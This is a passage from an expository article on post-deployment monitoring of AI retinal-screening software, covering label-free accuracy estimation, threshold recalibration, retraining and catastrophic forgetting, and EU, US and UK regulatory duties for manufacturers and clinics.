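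*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* calls for methods of this kind, which get more information from each label. They are risky if a new camera makes severe disease look healthy, because most misses would then be in the part of the sample that the programme barely checks. Each miss found there would have to count as 20. In a sample like the Indian one, a single such miss would lower the estimated sensitivity from 97% to 84%, so finding one by chance could cause a false alarm.

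### Estimating accuracy without labels

Because labels are expensive, researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the new images and the model's outputs alone. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is impossible without an assumption about the shift. Even someone who knew the source distribution p(x,y) and the distribution of target images q(x) could calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy only if the assumption left just one possible q(y|x), the distribution of labels given an image in the target population.

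Under all three explanations for the clinic's 260 flags, 260 of 1,000 photographs have red spots, so the unlabelled data are identical. But the software is correct for 900 patients if prevalence has doubled, for 861 under covariate shift, and for 820 if the camera has added spots to healthy eyes. A method that uses only the photographs must give the same accuracy estimate in all three cases, so it will be wrong in at least two.

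The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, where confidence is the probability the model gives to its own answer. If confidence were calibrated, this average would equal the accuracy. Neural networks are usually overconfident, especially on unfamiliar images, so the estimate tends to be too high.

Garg and colleagues use a threshold instead. Suppose a model is correct on 90% of the source photographs. They find the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of those photographs, say 0.70. If it exceeds 0.70 on only 82% of a new clinic's photographs, they estimate its accuracy there at 82%. In their experiments, mostly with everyday images, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method fails when a shift lowers the model's accuracy without lowering its confidence, which could happen if a new camera produces false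 spots.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong measure for screening, because it mostly reflects results on healthy patients. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOVAL, a tool that estimates sensitivity and other measures as well as accuracy. It adjusts the model's confidence separately for each predicted diagnosis until the average confidence matches how often that prediction was correct in the source data. One common adjustment divides the network's last-layer outputs by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, which lowers the model's confidence.

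With software that gives only a yes or no, this amounts to assuming that a flag is still right half the time and a clear result 98.8% of the time. At the clinic with 260 flags, the estimated accuracy would be

0.26 × 50% + 0.74 × 98.8% = 86.1%,

which is correct under covariate shift and wrong for the other two explanations. Software with detailed scores gives the method more to work with, but it still has to assume that a given level of confidence is right as often as before.

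The best version of MOVAL misestimated accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points, AUC by 8, sensitivity by 16 and PPV by 24 across two collections of everyday images and one of skin lesions. Most of these errors were smaller than those of earlier methods, but an estimate that is off by 16 points cannot reveal a fall in sensitivity from 97% to 90%. Li and colleagues did not test retinal photographs. A two-way decision on those might be easier, because the tests included tasks with up to 100 categories, many of them rare.

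Other methods compare several models or several hospitals, as *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes. Each depends on a different assumption:

| Method | Assumption | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight source images by how common they are in the target | Covariate shift | Labels come from OCT and prevalence rises |
| Reweight source images by diagnosis | Prevalence shift | A new camera changes how healthy eyes look |
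| Use the model's confidence | Confidence means the same as before | The model is confidently wrong |
| Compare several models' answers | Models disagree more when they are wrong more often | All the models learned the same shortcut |
| Relate accuracy to the size of the shift at other hospitals | The new shift resembles the earlier ones | No earlier hospital had this camera |

A new grading rule defeats all of them.

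Some methods aim to detect harmful changes without measuring accuracy. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one, D3M, which uses disagreement between models. The paper includes a proof that D3M detects deterioration from a limited number of images if certain assumptions about the shift hold.

Li and colleagues designed MOVAL mainly for acquisition shift, and they advise users to make sure that neither the labelling rules nor the patient population has changed. For a severe shift, they recommend checking a small labelled sample. A programme with gradual population drift therefore cannot rely on MOVAL's estimate, but it could use a sudden drop in the estimate to decide which clinic's photographs to grade first.

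### Recalibration, new thresholds and relabelling

Rotalinti and colleagues suggest diagnosing a problem in stages. A clinic would first check whether performance has deteriorated, then whether the patients or the measurements have changed, and finally whether the labelling rules have changed. The order is sensible, although a new rule for referrals is often easier to confirm than a change in patients, since someone will have announced it.

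For a prevalence shift, the odds correction or a new threshold is enough, and retraining would waste labels. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a nine-year study of seven models that predict kidney injury. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but their predicted probabilities became less accurate, partly because the frequency of kidney injury had changed.

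A hospital can also choose a threshold to suit its own patients. Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data*, did this for RetCAD, which scores retinopathy from 0 to 5. They compared its scores with eye examinations of 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. The table covers the 1,618 patients who had photographs:

| Refer if the score is above | Sensitivity, more-than-mild disease | Specificity | Severe cases missed |
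|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (manufacturer's setting) | 70.4% | 93.9% | 13 |
| 1.02 | 86.9% | 82.7% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 93.6% | 69.1% | 2 |

The threshold of 1.02 maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which weights the two equally. Poschkamp and colleagues preferred 0.1 because it misses fewer cases. Even at that threshold, fewer than half of the patients would have needed an ophthalmologist.

The gain may be smaller for new patients, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same people. They also warn that other populations may need different settings. A threshold of 0.1 could be especially fragile, since about two-thirds of eyes scored between 0 and 0.1. If a new camera raised every score by 0.1, the software would refer almost everyone.

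With a new camera, the developer needs to change only the threshold if the software still ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, as the North American network did on Nepali infants. If the ranking has deteriorated, the developer has to change the images or the model. Harmonization changes the images, for example by adjusting the new camera's colours to match the old camera's, but it can also remove real differences. If the new camera is in a district where more patients have dark retinas, matching the average colour would make those retinas look paler than they are.

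Retraining a model for a new device does not always require new expert labels. Ong and colleagues adapted a decade-old OCT model to an older scanner by first having the original model, the "teacher", mark the tissues on scans from that device. They then distorted the scans in various ways and trained a "student" model to reproduce the teacher's markings from the distorted versions. This should make the student less sensitive to differences between scanners. The method depends on the teacher being right most of the time. If the teacher consistently mistakes one tissue for another, the student will learn the same mistake, and experts will have to mark some scans by hand.

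After a concept shift, retraining on the old labels would only teach the model the old rule. Experts have to regrade photographs, but they may not need to regrade all of them. If a programme starts to refer some of the patients it used to grade as mild, they need to review only the photographs with a mild grade. If the model already gives higher scores to the regraded photographs that now call for referral, lowering the referral threshold is enough. If the new rule depends on a sign that the model never learned to recognize, the developer has to retrain the model.

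Ong and colleagues argue that the choice of remedy depends less on the source of a shift than on how much performance has dropped. That fits their examples, in which the correct markings had not changed and the only question was how much to retrain. It is poor advice for the other shifts. A new grading rule requires new labels even if the error is small, while a large error from a change in prevalence may need only a simple correction.

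### A choroid model and catastrophic forgetting

Retraining is hard to avoid when patients have a kind of disease that the training data lacked. Ong and colleagues wanted to measure the thickness and area of the choroid in patients with age-related macular degeneration, using a model that outlines the choroid and its blood vessels on OCT scans. The model had been trained on healthy eyes and worked well on them, but its performance fell markedly in these patients, by an amount that varied with the stage of the disease.

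In one patient, fluid or other material had lifted the layer of cells just above the choroid. The model counted the resulting bulge as part of the choroid, so it would have reported a much thicker choroid than the patient had, and no threshold could correct that error.

The researchers had experts outline the choroid on scans of diseased eyes and continued training the model on those scans. On the same patient's scan, the new version's outline was almost identical to the expert's. This is encouraging, but it is only one scan, and the researchers had not yet determined how many scans of each stage the model needs.

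The retrained model also had to still work on healthy eyes. If the new training images all show diseased eyes, retraining can change the network's weights in ways that harm performance on healthy ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

An invented example shows how it can cancel the benefit. Suppose 80% of a clinic's scans are of healthy eyes. The original model makes serious errors on 5% of healthy scans and 40% of diseased ones, for a total of

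0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

After retraining on diseased scans, it fails on only 10% of them, but on 15% of healthy ones. The total is now

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 10% = 14%.

A team that tested the new version only on diseased eyes would report a fourfold improvement, although the clinic would get more errors than before.

Guan and colleagues list three ways to limit forgetting. Rehearsal mixes old images into the new training data. It is the most direct method, but it requires access to the old images, which a hospital may not be allowed to share. Regularization penalizes changes to the weights. A simple version minimizes

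error on new images + λ Σ (new weight − old weight)²,

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to the old version and leaves it less room to learn. Freezing keeps part of the network unchanged, as when DeepMind and Moorfields retrained only the tissue network for a new scanner.

None of these methods guarantees that an updated model will still perform as well on the earlier kinds of patients. Each new version must therefore be tested on both the old and new kinds, with enough cases from rare groups to detect a drop in performance, so the sample-size problem recurs with every update.

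### Who has to monitor, and who may change the model

The manufacturer is mainly responsible for monitoring. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to keep checking that a product performs as validated, according to *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that the expected amount of monitoring depends on the product and how quickly its setting changes, and that regulators enforce the manufacturer's duties through audits and other checks. Regulators do not usually monitor products continuously themselves.

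The EU's AI Act will add further duties. Medical AI is likely to count as high-risk under the Act, but in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The earlier date covers stand-alone systems in eight listed categories. Retinal software comes under the Act through medical device law, so the later date appears to apply. The same reform also aims to remove double regulation (Wery, 2026, *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?*). The postponement does not suspend the monitoring that device law already requires.

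In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on future changes with the FDA through a predetermined change control plan. The plan states what the manufacturer may change, how it will test each change, and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A plan for retinal software might allow a separate threshold for each new camera if sensitivity stays above a set level in a test with enough severe cases. A plan would be less useful for unexpected changes, such as a new definition of referable disease.

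Many products seem to lack a monitoring plan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools included one.

In April 2026, the British medicines regulator's expert group recommended judging drift by its speed, size, cause and consequences, and setting limits in advance for when to issue a warning and when to act. A sudden, large drop in a diagnostic system's performance might justify suspending it at once, while a small, slow change in a screening tool could wait for routine recalibration. The group adds that drift can breach data protection law if it makes the software unfair to some patients. Its report is advisory and sets no numerical limits for eye screening.

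The rules make the manufacturer responsible for monitoring, but the clinics have the patients, the diagnoses and the information about new cameras or referral policies. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, recommend explicitly dividing responsibility between developers, camera makers, clinics and health authorities. They also recommend recording the exact software version, retesting the software after each update, and reporting ungradable images by site, camera and patient group. A clinic can report ungradable images every month without expert grading. Finding missed disease takes far more resources, and the Indian check depended on a large hospital network, two technology companies and a pool of 20 ophthalmologists.
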